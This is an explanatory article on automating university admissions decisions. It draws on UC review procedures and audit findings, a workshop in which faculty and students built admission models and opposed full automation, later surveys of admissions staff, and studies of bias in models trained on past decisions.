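# Opposition to fully automated university admissions, and the machine-learning support proposed for human reviewers

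## How applications are reviewed and where software can enter

At selective universities, people still do most of the work of choosing students. They read files, rate them and settle the close cases. Some universities have recently added software that summarises transcripts or scores essays, and researchers have built models that predict admission decisions, so how much of the work to hand over has become a practical question. In *Deliberating with AI* (Zhang, Walker and colleagues, 2023), faculty and students built such models from a graduate school's past decisions. Every participant opposed leaving the decision to a model, but several proposed ways that machine learning (fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules) could help human reviewers.

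### One application, from intake to decision

The University of California (UC) is a convenient example because it publishes its procedures and the state auditor has examined them. Suppose a student applied to UCLA, the university's Los Angeles campus, for fall 2026. According to UC's *Fact Sheet* (2026), applications opened in August 2025 and closed on December 1, reviewing began in November, and first decisions went out by the end of March.

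The file holds the student's courses and grades, a list of activities and honours, and answers to short essay prompts that UC calls personal insight questions. UC no longer accepts test scores. Students report their own grades, and the campus checks them against the official transcript only after the student has accepted an offer. Universities that process transcripts at the start must first enter every course into a database and put different schools' grades on a common scale.

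Two trained reviewers ("readers" in UC's vocabulary) then read the whole file independently, and each gives it one overall score, as UCLA's *Application Review Process for First-Years* explains. The California State Auditor's *The University of California* (2020), an audit covering general admissions at three UC campuses, describes the scale UCLA used at the time, which had seven steps from 1 ("Emphatically Recommend for Admission") to 5 ("Recommend Deny"), including two half-steps. If the two scores differed by more than a point, a third reviewer read the file, and the third score replaced the other two.

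Admissions staff then select from the rated pool. For some programmes, an academic department also takes part in the decision. One engineering and business programme at UC Berkeley, for instance, had two reviewers rate each file and a committee choose whom to recommend. In graduate admission, the setting of the workshop study, faculty members make the decisions.

A campus must also estimate how many admitted students will enroll. UCLA made 13,659 first-year offers for fall 2025 and enrolled 6,553 students, according to its *First-Year Profile*. A Berkeley spokesperson quoted in Open Campus' *UC Berkeley reclaims status as most selective campus in the UC system* (2026) called this planning "part science and part art". Campuses fill any remaining places from a waitlist. Some rejected applicants appeal. *Counselor gains insight into admissions process* (Ben-Shachar, 2010) profiles a college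 counselor who had helped several students appeal UCLA decisions, then became a UCLA reviewer to learn why the campus rejected such students. After more than 400 hours of reading applications, she no longer questioned the decisions.

### Holistic review and its weaknesses

The two UCLA reviewers practise holistic review, judging each applicant on the whole file rather than by a fixed formula. UCLA's criteria include coursework, personal qualities, likely contribution to the campus and response to hardship, and it states that they "carry no pre-assigned weights". The University of California (UC) adopted this approach in 2002, replacing an index that combined grades and test scores. The argument for it is that reviewers can consider context. For example, an applicant from a poorly funded rural school may have had no advanced courses to take, which a reviewer can allow for but a simple sum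 of grades and scores cannot. In its guide to the process, UC concedes that an algorithm would take much less time, effort and money, but defends human review as more equitable.

The auditor's findings weaken that defence. Neither Berkeley nor UCLA had written down how it chose among rated applicants. In 2019–20 UCLA's College of Letters and Science admitted only 18 percent of the applicants rated "Recommend for Admission", about 1,000 people, but admitted more than 1,100 with lower ratings. Athletic recruitment explained some of these cases, but the campus could not produce a documented reason for the others. Unwritten criteria also leave room for favours, and the auditor identified 42 applicants whom Berkeley had admitted through its regular process because of connections to donors or staff.

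Reviewers also differed in how they used the scale. Two Berkeley reviewers each read nearly 1,000 international applications from the same region. One gave the lowest rating to 80 percent of the files and the highest to 4 percent; the other gave the lowest to 44 percent and the highest to 20 percent. They read different files, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Training had not removed the problem. On practice files, for which the campus had set the correct rating in advance, Berkeley's reviewers matched that rating about 60 percent of the time and UCLA's 75 percent. UCLA's reviewers were almost always within one point.

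However, a one-point difference in a single rating can greatly change an applicant's chance of admission. At UCLA's College of Letters and Science, applicants with two ratings of 2 had a 93 percent chance, while those with a 2 and a 3 had a 31 percent chance. Part of that drop must reflect real differences between applicants, since a file that receives a 3 from any reviewer is probably weaker on average. But a one-point gap did not trigger a third review, so the procedure did not protect applicants who were assigned a strict reviewer.

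The audit provides less evidence about bias. Reviewers at all three campuses could see applicants' names and native languages, and at some campuses gender or birthplace as well. The auditor cited research that such details can influence readers unconsciously, but did not measure whether they had done so at these campuses. The admissions directors at Berkeley and UCLA wanted to keep showing the details, and Berkeley's director argued that they supply context. Berkeley had also let the second reviewer see the first reviewer's rating, which undermines the purpose of having two reviewers.

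UC has since fixed some of these problems. By October 2022, all campuses had shown that they hide the first rating from the second reviewer, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-113 Recommendation 7 Responses*. A year later, the auditor still classed the recommendation on training and monitoring as "Partially Implemented", partly because some campuses did not check reviewers' accuracy robustly after training. UC says it sends reviewers blind test files during the season to keep their scoring consistent. UCLA calls its process "highly reliable", but after the audit such claims need figures to support them.

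### Volume and cost

Much of the strain on reviewers comes from the volume of applications. UCLA received 145,085 first-year applications for fall 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* reports that UCLA has more than 300 reviewers, typically working or retired high-school counselors. Reading every file twice takes about 290,000 reads, or somewhat under 970 per person in a season of at most five months. In 2010, by Ben-Shachar's figures, roughly 160 reviewers handled 57,600 applications. UCLA has nearly doubled its reviewing staff since then, but the number of applications per reviewer has still risen from 360 to about 480. First-year applications rose again to 146,692 for fall 2026, according to the University of California's *UCLA* data page.

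Campuses add seasonal staff to handle the peak workload. UC San Diego's admissions team grows from 50 people to nearly 300, and UC Davis's from 65 to almost 150. New reviewers at Davis have to score about a hundred sample files before they review real applications.

The University of Michigan received over 115,000 undergraduate applications for fall 2026, and the admissions director of its business school told a conference that each application takes half an hour, Higher Ed Dive reported. The same report gives an annual cost of $500,000, which is for the 125 to 150 part-time readers who help review application essays, not for the whole admissions review. At half an hour each, 115,000 applications would take 57,500 hours, and $500,000 would work out to less than nine dollars an hour. Either permanent staff do much of the reading on their ordinary salaries, or most applications get much less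 than half an hour. Both may be true, since the business school also asks for a portfolio that other applicants do not submit.

Universities can also reduce reviewers' work without software. The University of Georgia, where applications have about doubled in eight years, spends around $150,000 a cycle on part-time essay readers. It decided to drop its supplemental essay for fall 2027 after finding that staff learned little from it that they had not learned from the main essay. Georgia, Michigan and Rice University said at the same conference that they do not use AI to read applications, and UC says the same of its own review.

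### Decision support and decision automation

When universities use software in admissions, the most important distinction is who makes the decision. In decision support, a system gives information to a person, who judges the applicant and can decide otherwise. In Syracuse University's new process, for example, generative AI converts an applicant's grades to a uniform scale, gathers information on the high school and drafts a short summary for the file. Reviewers can also ask it questions about the application. According to the university's announcement, reported in Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*, the admissions team still reviews every application and makes every decision.

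Decision automation means that a system's output determines whether an applicant is admitted, with no person judging the case. It does not require AI. UC guarantees a place at one of its campuses, though not necessarily the one the student wants, to Californians in the top 9 percent of their high school or of the state. A class rank can settle the matter, regardless of the essays. A university can also promise to avoid AI and still automate decisions. UC describes first-year review as "a human process, not an algorithm", yet in its 2021 replies to the auditor it mentioned a scoring system used in place of application readers at its Riverside campus, and "an automated (non-human) process" for transfer applications at some campuses. These definitions are clear at the extremes, but less so when a person formally decides and rarely departs from the output. How such cases are classified has legal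 as well as practical consequences.

One of the two kinds of model that come up repeatedly in the debate is a statistical model of past decisions, which learns from earlier applications and their outcomes. It is trained on a table with one row per past applicant, columns for information such as grades and test scores, and a final column that records whether the committee admitted the person. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match that final column as closely as possible. Given a new applicant, the model estimates how likely the committee would have been to admit them. It forecasts the committee's behaviour and does not directly predict how the student would do at university. Zhang and colleagues instead used their models to help people see patterns in old decisions, including biased ones, and discuss what to change.

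Developers first train a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, then train it further to follow instructions. It can summarise a recommendation letter, score an essay against a rubric or answer a question about a transcript without any record of the university's past admissions decisions. An LLM is therefore much easier to adopt than a model of those decisions, which needs years of local data in usable form.

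McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh (2023), in *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education*, examined 62 papers that proposed algorithms for universities, with admissions as one of eight purposes. They found that the proposals had shifted from rule-based systems towards neural networks, whose workings are harder to explain, and that their aims had widened towards automated decisions. This is a trend in what researchers propose, and universities may not follow it.

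### Five points of entry

Software can enter the process at five points, and the later it enters, the more of the outcome it can affect.

Data entry is the most modest use of software. Georgia Tech is introducing a tool that reads transfer students' transcripts, so staff won't have to type each course into a database. Mistakes can still hurt an applicant, but anyone can find them by comparing the entry with the transcript. The University of Pennsylvania uses AI only for this kind of work, which it calls "administrative rather than evaluative".

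When software writes a summary, as at Syracuse, it begins to influence what a busy reviewer notices. An omission from the summary is harder to catch than a mistyped grade, because the reviewer has to open the full file to see that anything is missing.

Scoring goes further, because it involves judging quality. At Virginia Tech, a model and a human reader both score applicants' short essays, and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses AI programs to supply "data points" about essays and transcripts. Caltech's use is harder to classify, because the software gathers new evidence and people assess it. An AI voice interviewed some early applicants on video about their research projects, and faculty and admissions officers reviewed the recordings.

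Ranking orders the whole pool by a score or by a model's estimate of what the committee would have decided. Reviewers make every decision only if they read the whole list. If a university has time to read only the top 20,000 of 100,000 files, the other 80,000 applicants are rejected because of their rank, even though no one configured the software to reject anybody.

The last point where software can enter is the decision itself, where its output goes to the applicant with no reviewer in between. UC's guarantee works this way, but it only offers places, and its rule is short enough to print in a brochure. A model trained on past decisions and given the same authority would also reject applicants, for reasons that may be difficult to state.

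## What faculty and students said after building admissions models themselves

Developers of software for universities seldom consult the people it will affect. McConvey and colleagues found little use of educational theory, stakeholder involvement or consideration of possible harms in most of the 62 proposals they reviewed. Zhang and colleagues did involve stakeholders, in a workshop where faculty and students from one US public university built admissions models with a web tool, argued over the results and then suggested how such software might be useful.

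### The participants and the data

Nine master's students and seven faculty members took part in four online sessions, each with three to five people and lasting two to two and a half hours. Students and faculty met separately because a student might hesitate to disagree with someone who could later teach them. Only some of the faculty had served on an admissions committee. On average, participants rated their knowledge of programming and algorithms as basic. The paper identifies participants only by label, F for faculty and P for students.

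The data were anonymised records of 2,207 people who applied to one master's programme at the same university between 2013 and 2019, or about 315 a year. That is far fewer than apply to UCLA, but the programme's reviewers are faculty members with other work to do. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not obtain essays or recommendation letters.

This left 18 features, the pieces of information a model uses. They covered scores on the three parts of the GRE (a standardised test for graduate admission), undergraduate grades, the ranking tier of the applicant's previous university, advanced degrees, awards, work experience, gender, ethnicity and whether the applicant was the first in the family to earn a bachelor's degree. Some of these were crude. The researchers counted awards by category, so a national prize added the same amount as a departmental one. They measured work experience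 from the start of the first job to the end of the latest, including any gaps. The university's reviewers may not consider gender or ethnicity, but the researchers kept both features so that participants could discuss them.

The researchers chose linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A higher total means a stronger prediction of admission. They fitted the weights on 70 percent of the applicants and tested the model on the other 30 percent, about 660 people. With all 18 features, linear regression and three other types of model matched the committee's decision 75 to 80 percent of the time. At 80 percent, a model would disagree with the committee on about 130 of the test applicants.

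That percentage cannot show who was right, and it is hard to judge without the admission rate, which the researchers do not discuss. If committees had rejected 70 percent of applicants, for example, a program that rejected everyone would have been 70 percent accurate.

### Building and inspecting the models

Each group looked through the old data and a model trained on all 18 features. The model's weights roughly showed what committees had rewarded. Work experience had a comparatively large positive weight. One student was surprised that the GRE counted for more than the standing of an applicant's university. Students also hadn't expected research awards to have a small negative weight. Faculty members were less surprised, perhaps because most had served on a committee. F4 pointed out how much past reviewers had relied on the GRE, which the programme no longer used.

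Each of these weights estimates how much a feature matters when all the others stay the same, but related features, such as grades and academic awards, often rise and fall together. A slightly negative weight on research awards therefore does not mean that committees disliked research.

Participants then moved to separate online rooms, each with a facilitator, and chose the features for their own model. The table converts some of Zhang and colleagues' percentages into numbers of people.

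| Feature | Students who included it (of 9) | Faculty who included it (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 9 | 7 |
| First in family with a bachelor's degree | 8 | 7 |
| Undergraduate grades | 8 | 6 |
| GRE verbal score | 7 | 4 |
| Tier of previous university | 4 | 6 |
| Ethnicity | 4 | 5 |
| Gender | 1 | 4 |
| Already holds a master's degree | 1 | 6 |

Faculty members included gender and ethnicity in their models more often than students did, but they tended to avoid discussing these features in the group, while students were more open. F4 said in her interview that people in admissions had historically avoided the topics of ethnicity and diversity. A committee that discusses its criteria only in meetings could easily miss what its members think about them.

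Participants often argued from their own experience. P5's grades had suffered because she worked several jobs as a student, so she wanted the GRE to count as later evidence of her ability. F4 saw the test as a barrier for people with little access to preparation, such as a Blackfeet applicant in rural Montana. She later told the researchers that a colleague's argument for including it had hurt her so much that she looked away from the screen. P3 objected that the records listed only "male" and "female", and she could not tell what a model would do with a non-binary applicant.

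The group then reconvened at an online whiteboard that showed everyone's choices and reasons, and chose features for a joint model. The majority decided and the facilitator broke ties, because unanimity on every feature would have taken too long. The tool trained the joint model and a separate one for each participant, and people inspected the results on four screens.

One screen compared the weights in the two models. P3 had left first-generation status out of her own model, but changed her mind when she saw that the group's model did not penalise those students for it. Another screen showed anonymised profiles of past applicants, with the model's prediction next to the committee's decision. F2 noticed that several applicants accepted by the committee but rejected by his models had high quantitative GRE scores and lower scores elsewhere. He concluded that reviewers had overvalued that part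 of the test. F1 found an applicant with a high GRE score and low grades, and wondered whether they were returning to study after some years of work.

The remaining screens showed the models' errors and two mathematical measures of fairness. Demographic parity holds when a model accepts the same share of applicants from every group. Equal opportunity holds when it accepts the same share of *qualified* applicants from every group. The only measure of "qualified" in these data was whether the committee had admitted the applicant, so a model could satisfy equal opportunity and still reproduce the committee's bias. Participants found the fairness screen difficult, and the researchers moved the discussion to diversity and social class. P7 still pointed out that a model has to be fair to each individual as well as in aggregate.

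### Disagreement over errors

Students and faculty disagreed most clearly about which errors do more harm. In the workshop, a false positive was an applicant the model accepted but the past committee had rejected, and a false negative was the reverse. Nearly all the students preferred a model with many false positives. P1 described this as "erring on the side of giving people a chance", and thought it could correct for bias in the old decisions. P3 felt admitting an unqualified candidate might help that person and would not harm anyone else.

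Faculty members preferred few false positives. F3 argued that it is worse to admit a student who cannot succeed, because the university is then partly to blame.

Both arguments assume more than the data can show. A false positive means only that the model and the committee disagreed. The applicant could be F3's failing student or P1's overlooked talent, and nobody can check, because the programme has no record of how rejected applicants fared elsewhere. It does not systematically collect employment details even for its own graduates, and their grades are mostly too high to tell them apart.

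P3's argument has another weakness because places are limited. If a model admits as many people as the committee did, it must make equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, because every applicant it adds takes the place of one it drops. A programme can have more of one error than the other only by changing the size of the class. The students' preference makes more sense for a shortlist, where a model that lets more applicants through gives reviewers more to read but doesn't take a place from anyone.

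Zhang and colleagues suggest that the students remembered being applicants and judged errors from an applicant's point of view, whereas faculty members thought of the institution. They add that faculty members, with no good measure of student success, may simply have trusted the colleagues who made the original decisions.

Some participants were more interested in what they could learn from the errors. P6 wanted to know whether the applicants on whom model and committee disagreed shared features, which might expose a group that reviewers had treated unfairly. F5 thought the more pressing harm came from the shortage of time and people for review. She asked "how do we help committees in the future", rather than reinforce past committees.

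### Opposition to automation and the proposed aids

In the closing interviews, all sixteen participants opposed any tool that would fully automate admissions decisions. Several suggested other uses for machine learning, and five of these ideas were specific enough to develop.

Two of the proposals came from students and concerned bias. P1 called the screen of applicant profiles a "bias checker", meaning that reviewers could compare their own judgements with a model's and use the differences to challenge their biases. P7 proposed a what-if analysis that would show reviewers the likely consequences of their decision-making habits before they opened any applications.

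The faculty proposals were mainly about workload. F6 had criticised the profile screen for showing too little about each person, and called the use of models for prediction "exactly the wrong approach". To help overwhelmed reviewers, he wanted the screen to summarise each applicant's important characteristics. F2 suggested software to identify the "wildcards" and "Larry Birds" (after the basketball star) in the applicant pool. F5 proposed reminders for reviewers to pace themselves or to look at particular parts of the file.

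This division is understandable, because students are judged and faculty members read the applications. There were so few proposals, though, that one more from either group could have made the division less clear. F4, for example, a faculty member, cared a great deal about bias, but her suggestions did not involve software.

P1's bias check, as he described it, depends on a model predicting the committee's decision. F6 rejected this kind of prediction, but in P1's proposal the reviewer would use it to question a judgement rather than to make one. F6's summaries and F5's reminders do not need such a prediction.

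The researchers also asked for solutions that did not involve technology, and most answers concerned stages before or after the review. P7 wanted outreach, mentoring and pathway programmes, which she said were necessary if the university wanted more Hispanic students like her. P3 asked for more funding so that admitted students who could not afford tuition could still enrol. F4 recruited students of colour by building relationships with them early, and recommended that others do so more deliberately.

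F4 also called for open conversations among reviewers about AI, its biases and the importance of diversity, and was disappointed that these rarely happened. She suggested adapting "futuring", an exercise from her teaching. Committee members would imagine scenarios such as a society recovering from COVID, rate how likely and how desirable each was, and list the qualities people would need in it. They could then look for those qualities in applicants.

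None of the software proposals can replace these measures. A bias check cannot help students who never apply, and it does little for those who are admitted but cannot afford to attend.

### Possible reasons for the opposition

Zhang and colleagues report the unanimous opposition in half a sentence, without listing reasons. Comments from earlier in the sessions suggest some possible reasons, but participants were reacting to a particular model and had not been asked why they opposed automation.

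Several comments were about missing information. P6 found two applicants whom the models had rejected and the committee had accepted, and could only guess that their essays or other unseen material explained the difference. When F6 examined a profile, he said he would read the personal essay next. The data had no column for the qualities participants most wanted in applicants, such as a clear purpose and a passion for learning. If this was their main objection, a system that reads essays might answer part of it. Participants could not have had such a system in mind, because the sessions took place before the journal received the paper in July 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until that November.

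Participants also doubted that a model would weigh facts about an applicant in relation to each other. P2 did not want applicants to be penalized when difficult courses had lowered their grades. F3 wanted if-then rules that would change the weight of one feature depending on the value of another. The workshop's linear regression could not do this because it gave each feature the same weight for every applicant. A decision tree can, so this objection applies more to linear regression than to automation in general.

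More data or a better method would not remove the concern about copying past committees. F5's remark about reinforcing them and F2's criticism of the GRE scores suggest that some participants did not consider the old decisions a good standard, and a model that matched the committee perfectly would reproduce what they disliked.

Responsibility may have mattered too. F3 said the university would be at fault if it admitted students who then failed. She might have found that harder to accept if no person had judged the applicant, though she did not say so. Zhang and colleagues interpreted the way participants chose features as showing a general wish to return control to people. That interpretation would fit any of these reasons.

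The unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had introduced the tool as an alternative to automated decisions and asked questions throughout the session that prompted participants to compare human and automated judgement. Facilitators sat with participants during the individual exercises and helped those who struggled, though F1 still declined to use parts of the tool because it made her feel stupid. Nobody recorded participants' opinions of automation beforehand, so the study cannot show that building a model changed them.

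The sample was small and consisted of volunteers from one university. If one in six people there favoured automation, even a random sample of sixteen would include none of them about one time in twenty, since (5/6)^16 is roughly 0.05.

All the students had been admitted to the programme and enrolled. Rejected applicants might have disliked automation even more, or they might have preferred a consistent model to the committee that turned them down. The researchers acknowledge this gap and recommend including rejected applicants in future studies. They did not build or test any of the proposed aids, so the workshop is evidence that people wanted this help, but not that it works.

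### What reviewers and admissions staff have said since

Later studies have asked people who work in admissions about their difficulties, though none repeats the workshop. For *BiasEye*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven experienced reviewers at local universities in China and asked, among other things, which functions they would add to their screening software. These reviewers also said they had too many files and too little time. They had one or two weeks to finish and usually read during breaks from other work or study. The interruptions made it harder to remember how they had judged earlier applicants.

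The reviewers' complaints suggested that they needed an easier way to revise scores, which nobody in the workshop had raised. One reviewer lowered high scores from early in the pile when stronger applicants appeared later. Another admitted that the reading order could be unfair to applicants read early, and could not guarantee correcting for it. The software made such corrections tedious because reviewers had to reopen each application and rely on their memory of it.

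The interviews also covered bias in detail, whereas in the workshop mainly the students discussed it. The interviewers asked directly about four biases, such as letting one strong part of an application affect the assessment of the rest. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that some reviewers were unaware of bias in their own scoring or underestimated it. This may help explain the faculty proposals in the workshop, since people notice a lack of time more easily than their own bias. Liu and colleagues later built a tool that shows reviewers possible inconsistencies in their scores. In a trial with 20 people, the tool made participants more aware of bias and more confident in their final decisions, but it also increased their mental effort.

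In a larger survey, about 140 members of NAGAP, an association for graduate enrollment professionals, rated the ethics of 13 possible uses of AI by graduate programmes on a scale from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). ETS, which runs the GRE, carried out the survey with NAGAP in February 2025, and Gooch and Haviland (2026) report the results in *The Algorithm at the Gate*.

Judging an application's overall quality without further human evaluation came last, with an average of 1.54. That average could reflect a nearly even split between "clearly unethical" and "likely unethical", though it could also include a few favourable answers. The survey therefore supports the workshop's result on full automation, among people who had not spent two hours with a model.

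Staff were more tolerant of AI that evaluates applicants before a person does. A first-pass evaluation for later human review averaged 2.89, an overall score based on several application materials averaged 2.70, and an evaluation of essays and letters averaged 2.55. All the uses that involve judging applicants were above the scale's midpoint of 2.5, except decisions without human review and interviews conducted by AI, which averaged 1.93. Gooch and Haviland conclude that these professionals see using AI to evaluate applicants as unethical, but their figures support this only for those two uses. One undergraduate research programme has already tried a first pass of this sort. In *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026), an LLM scored every applicant to the programme and a coordinator drew up the shortlist.

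About 73 percent of the staff in the ETS survey agreed that AI would make candidates easier to evaluate within two to four years, but 71 percent disagreed that it would make admissions fairer. About a sixth of the association's members chose to respond, and only about a third of those respondents made final decisions on applications.

In *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026) analysed survey responses from 345 admissions professionals, most of them directors, deans or vice presidents. In the 2024–25 cycle, 5 percent of institutions used AI to sort and process applications, 3 percent to analyse written materials and 1 percent to score them automatically. Many more were interested in using it, 19 percent for analysis and 16 percent for scoring.

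Neither survey shows whether reviewers want the aids proposed in the workshop. Both covered AI that recruits, answers or evaluates applicants, but had no option for AI that helps reviewers examine their own judgement (for example, by checking for bias) or pace their reading. Rejected applicants were not included in the workshop, the interviews or either survey.

At least one university has adopted something close to the approach F6 considered wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a highly selective US institution where reviewers see a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, produced by a model trained on past admissions data. People still make the final decisions.

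## Objections to what a model learns and what it leaves out

### Copying past decisions

A model of past admissions decisions learns only from the committee's verdicts, and the data don't show which of those were mistakes. If the committee used to mark down applicants from a certain region, training will push the model to do the same, because that fits the data better.

A university could instead train a model on how well its students later did, but it has those results only for applicants who were admitted and enrolled, which distorts what the model learns. Suppose a committee admits applicants with poor grades only when they have an outstanding recommendation letter, and the model is not given the letters. All the students with poor grades in the training data will have had outstanding letters, and many will do well. The model will learn that poor grades matter little, and will accept applicants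 with poor grades and ordinary letters, whom the committee had good reason to reject. More years of data will not help, because results for applicants like these will be missing every year.

National records can supply some of the missing data on rejected applicants. Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, used the National Student Clearinghouse, a US database of enrollments and degrees, to find out which of some 300,000 applicants had earned a bachelor's degree within six years. A university could learn from such records whether the people it rejected had graduated elsewhere, but not how they would have done on its own courses.

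An invented example shows how little we can learn from a model's agreement with a committee. Suppose the two agree on 800 of 1,000 files, or 80 percent, which was about the best rate in the workshop. Suppose also that every file has a correct decision and that the committee got 150 of them wrong.

If the committee was right in all 200 disagreements, the model has repeated all 150 of the committee's mistakes and added 200 of its own, so it is right about only 650 of the 1,000 files. But if all the committee's mistakes are among the 200 disagreements, the model has corrected every one and is right about 950 files. The agreement rate is 80 percent in both cases. A rate of 100 percent would be no more reassuring, since the model would then repeat all 150 mistakes.

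### St George's Hospital Medical School

A London medical school relied on this kind of agreement in the 1980s. Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's and one of its admissions assessors, wanted to save time on written applications and make the assessors more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants, then wrote a program to imitate them. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the assessors, and the two agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening, which eliminated about three-quarters of applicants before the interview.

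The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reported that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. (IEEE Spectrum puts the number of applicants at 2,500.) The 1979 test could not have exposed this bias, because the assessors had the same preferences and the test counted each biased rejection as a success for the program.

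Some staff noticed during an internal review that the program had rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *st georges medical school*, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures. It also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

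Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". Both sides of the debate can use this remark. It confirms that a program built to match a committee will inherit the committee's prejudices. But it also means the prejudices came from the human assessors, who might have gone on applying them without leaving proof, whereas the program's written rules gave the commission concrete evidence.

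St George's also had a better record than most other London medical schools. About 12 percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990, found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, after allowing for qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. This points to direct discrimination by the people or programs that read the forms, even after St George's had stopped using its program.

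The program made the school's bias harder for its own staff to challenge. Many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection find out how any program they use works, and that no one person be solely responsible for a stage of the process.

### When copying helps

A model that copies a committee may still improve on the method it replaces. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) used 13,248 applications to a selective US institution from the 2019–20 admissions cycle. The institution had sorted applicants into three pools, mainly by test scores, and its staff read the top pool first but eventually read every file. The researchers trained a model on 80 percent of the applications, without the SAT or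 ACT scores, and tested it on the remaining 2,650.

The test-score method had put 1,509 of these applicants in the top pool, including 82.5 percent of those the institution eventually admitted. The model's pool, which was the same size, included 91.9 percent of those admitted. A version of the model trained without sensitive attributes such as race, sex and family income included 87.1 percent. The table shows the make-up of each pool. "Legacy" applicants are relatives of alumni.

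| Group | All applicants | Top pool by test scores | Top pool by model | Top pool by model without sensitive attributes | Admitted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities | 14.6% | 8.7% | 22.9% | 14.6% | 26.9% |
| Women | 29.2% | 28.6% | 40.0% | 31.5% | 45.3% |
| Legacy | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.1% |

The model brought more women, minority applicants and legacy applicants into the top pool because the committee had admitted them at higher rates than their test scores alone would suggest. Removing the sensitive attributes undid most of the gain for women and minorities but left the legacy share unchanged, because legacy status was not among them. Whoever chooses the model's inputs therefore decides which of the committee's past preferences it keeps. Of the 62 proposals that McConvey and colleagues reviewed, 27 used at least one protected attribute, such as race,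 sex, age or disability.

These results do not mean that a university should keep copying its 2019–20 decisions. The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, so a model trained on older decisions might now reproduce a policy that the university has had to abandon. Lee and colleagues tested their model on applicants from the same year as its training data, and they warn that it may do worse in another year. They want universities that use such a model to check regularly that it still reflects their values, because thoughtless use could "cement existing inequities". They also intended their model to organise the reading of applications, whereas the GRADE system in the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin was meant to reduce the amount of reading.

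### Essays and other missing context

Lee and colleagues' model had over 1,400 columns of data, far more than the workshop's 18 features, but it still lacked recommendation letters, transcripts and the essays applicants had written for that particular college. It gave most rejected applicants a low probability of admission, but its probabilities for admitted applicants were spread across the whole range. The model could identify many applications that had little chance, but it captured much less of why the committee chose the people it did. The researchers suspect that the missing documents would help explain those choices.

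Some context for an admissions decision is not in any single applicant's file. Lee and colleagues give the example of a cellist, whose admission can reduce other cellists' chances because the orchestra also needs other instruments. Their model evaluated each applicant separately, so it could not account for this.

Language models can at least read the essays. Lira and colleagues tested how well they do this on 309,594 applications from 2008–09, each with an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or job. Research assistants and 36 admissions officers read 3,131 of the essays and marked which of seven personal qualities each one showed: prosocial purpose (wanting to help others), leadership, teamwork, learning, perseverance, intrinsic motivation and goal pursuit. The researchers then trained a separate version of the language model RoBERTa on the ratings for each quality and applied these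 versions to the rest of the essays.

The model reproduced the ratings well. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with the research assistants' ratings and 0.62 with the admissions officers', where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The officers had received only brief training and agreed poorly with one another (their average correlation was 0.28). *Dear admission committee…* (de Boer, Van Rijnsoever and de Bresser, 2024) describes poor agreement as a common problem when people score application essays. A model can match its raters better than they match each other because it learns what their judgements have in common and ignores much of the individual variation.

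Lira and colleagues also compared how well the officers' and the model's ratings predicted graduation. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen graduate has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-graduate, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The officers' ratings reached 0.587 and the model's 0.603, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Neither predicts graduation well on its own. Adding test scores, demographic details and a record of activities to the model's scores raised the AUC to about 0.69 in the larger sample.

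This partly answers the workshop participants who wanted to know what was in the essays. A model can find specified qualities in a short text about as well as admissions officers can, but this does not show that it can judge hardship or an unusual career, which often requires comparing the essay with the transcript and the applicant's school. P5's low grades, for example, look different once the reviewer knows how many jobs she had. None of the seven scores was designed to capture that connection. The model also made mistakes that no human reader would, such as giving a very high score for prosocial purpose to the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter". Lira and colleagues recommend using such models to support human judgement, not replace it.

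### Family income in the essay

Reading the essays can create a different problem if they reveal how wealthy an applicant's family is. In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021) examined about 240,000 essays by 60,000 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. They measured content with a program that groups words into topics by how often they occur together. The 70 resulting topics included school subjects, family and competitions. To measure style, they used software that counts features such as commas, long words and pronouns.

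SAT scores explained 12 percent of the variation in household income, essay style 13 percent, and essay topics 16 percent. Topics and style together explained 17 percent. Topics alone explained 49 percent of the variation in SAT scores. Applicants who wrote about "seeking answers" tended to have higher scores, while those who wrote about managing their time tended to have lower ones.

"Strongly related" in the title is generous for the income result, since more than four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained. The comparison with the SAT still matters, because many people criticise the test for favouring wealthier applicants, and UC has since stopped considering test scores but kept the essays. Alvero and colleagues showed that the essays contain information about income that a reviewer or a model could use, even if nobody intends it. They did not study how reviewers scored the essays,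 so they cannot show that UC's reviewers favoured wealthier writers.

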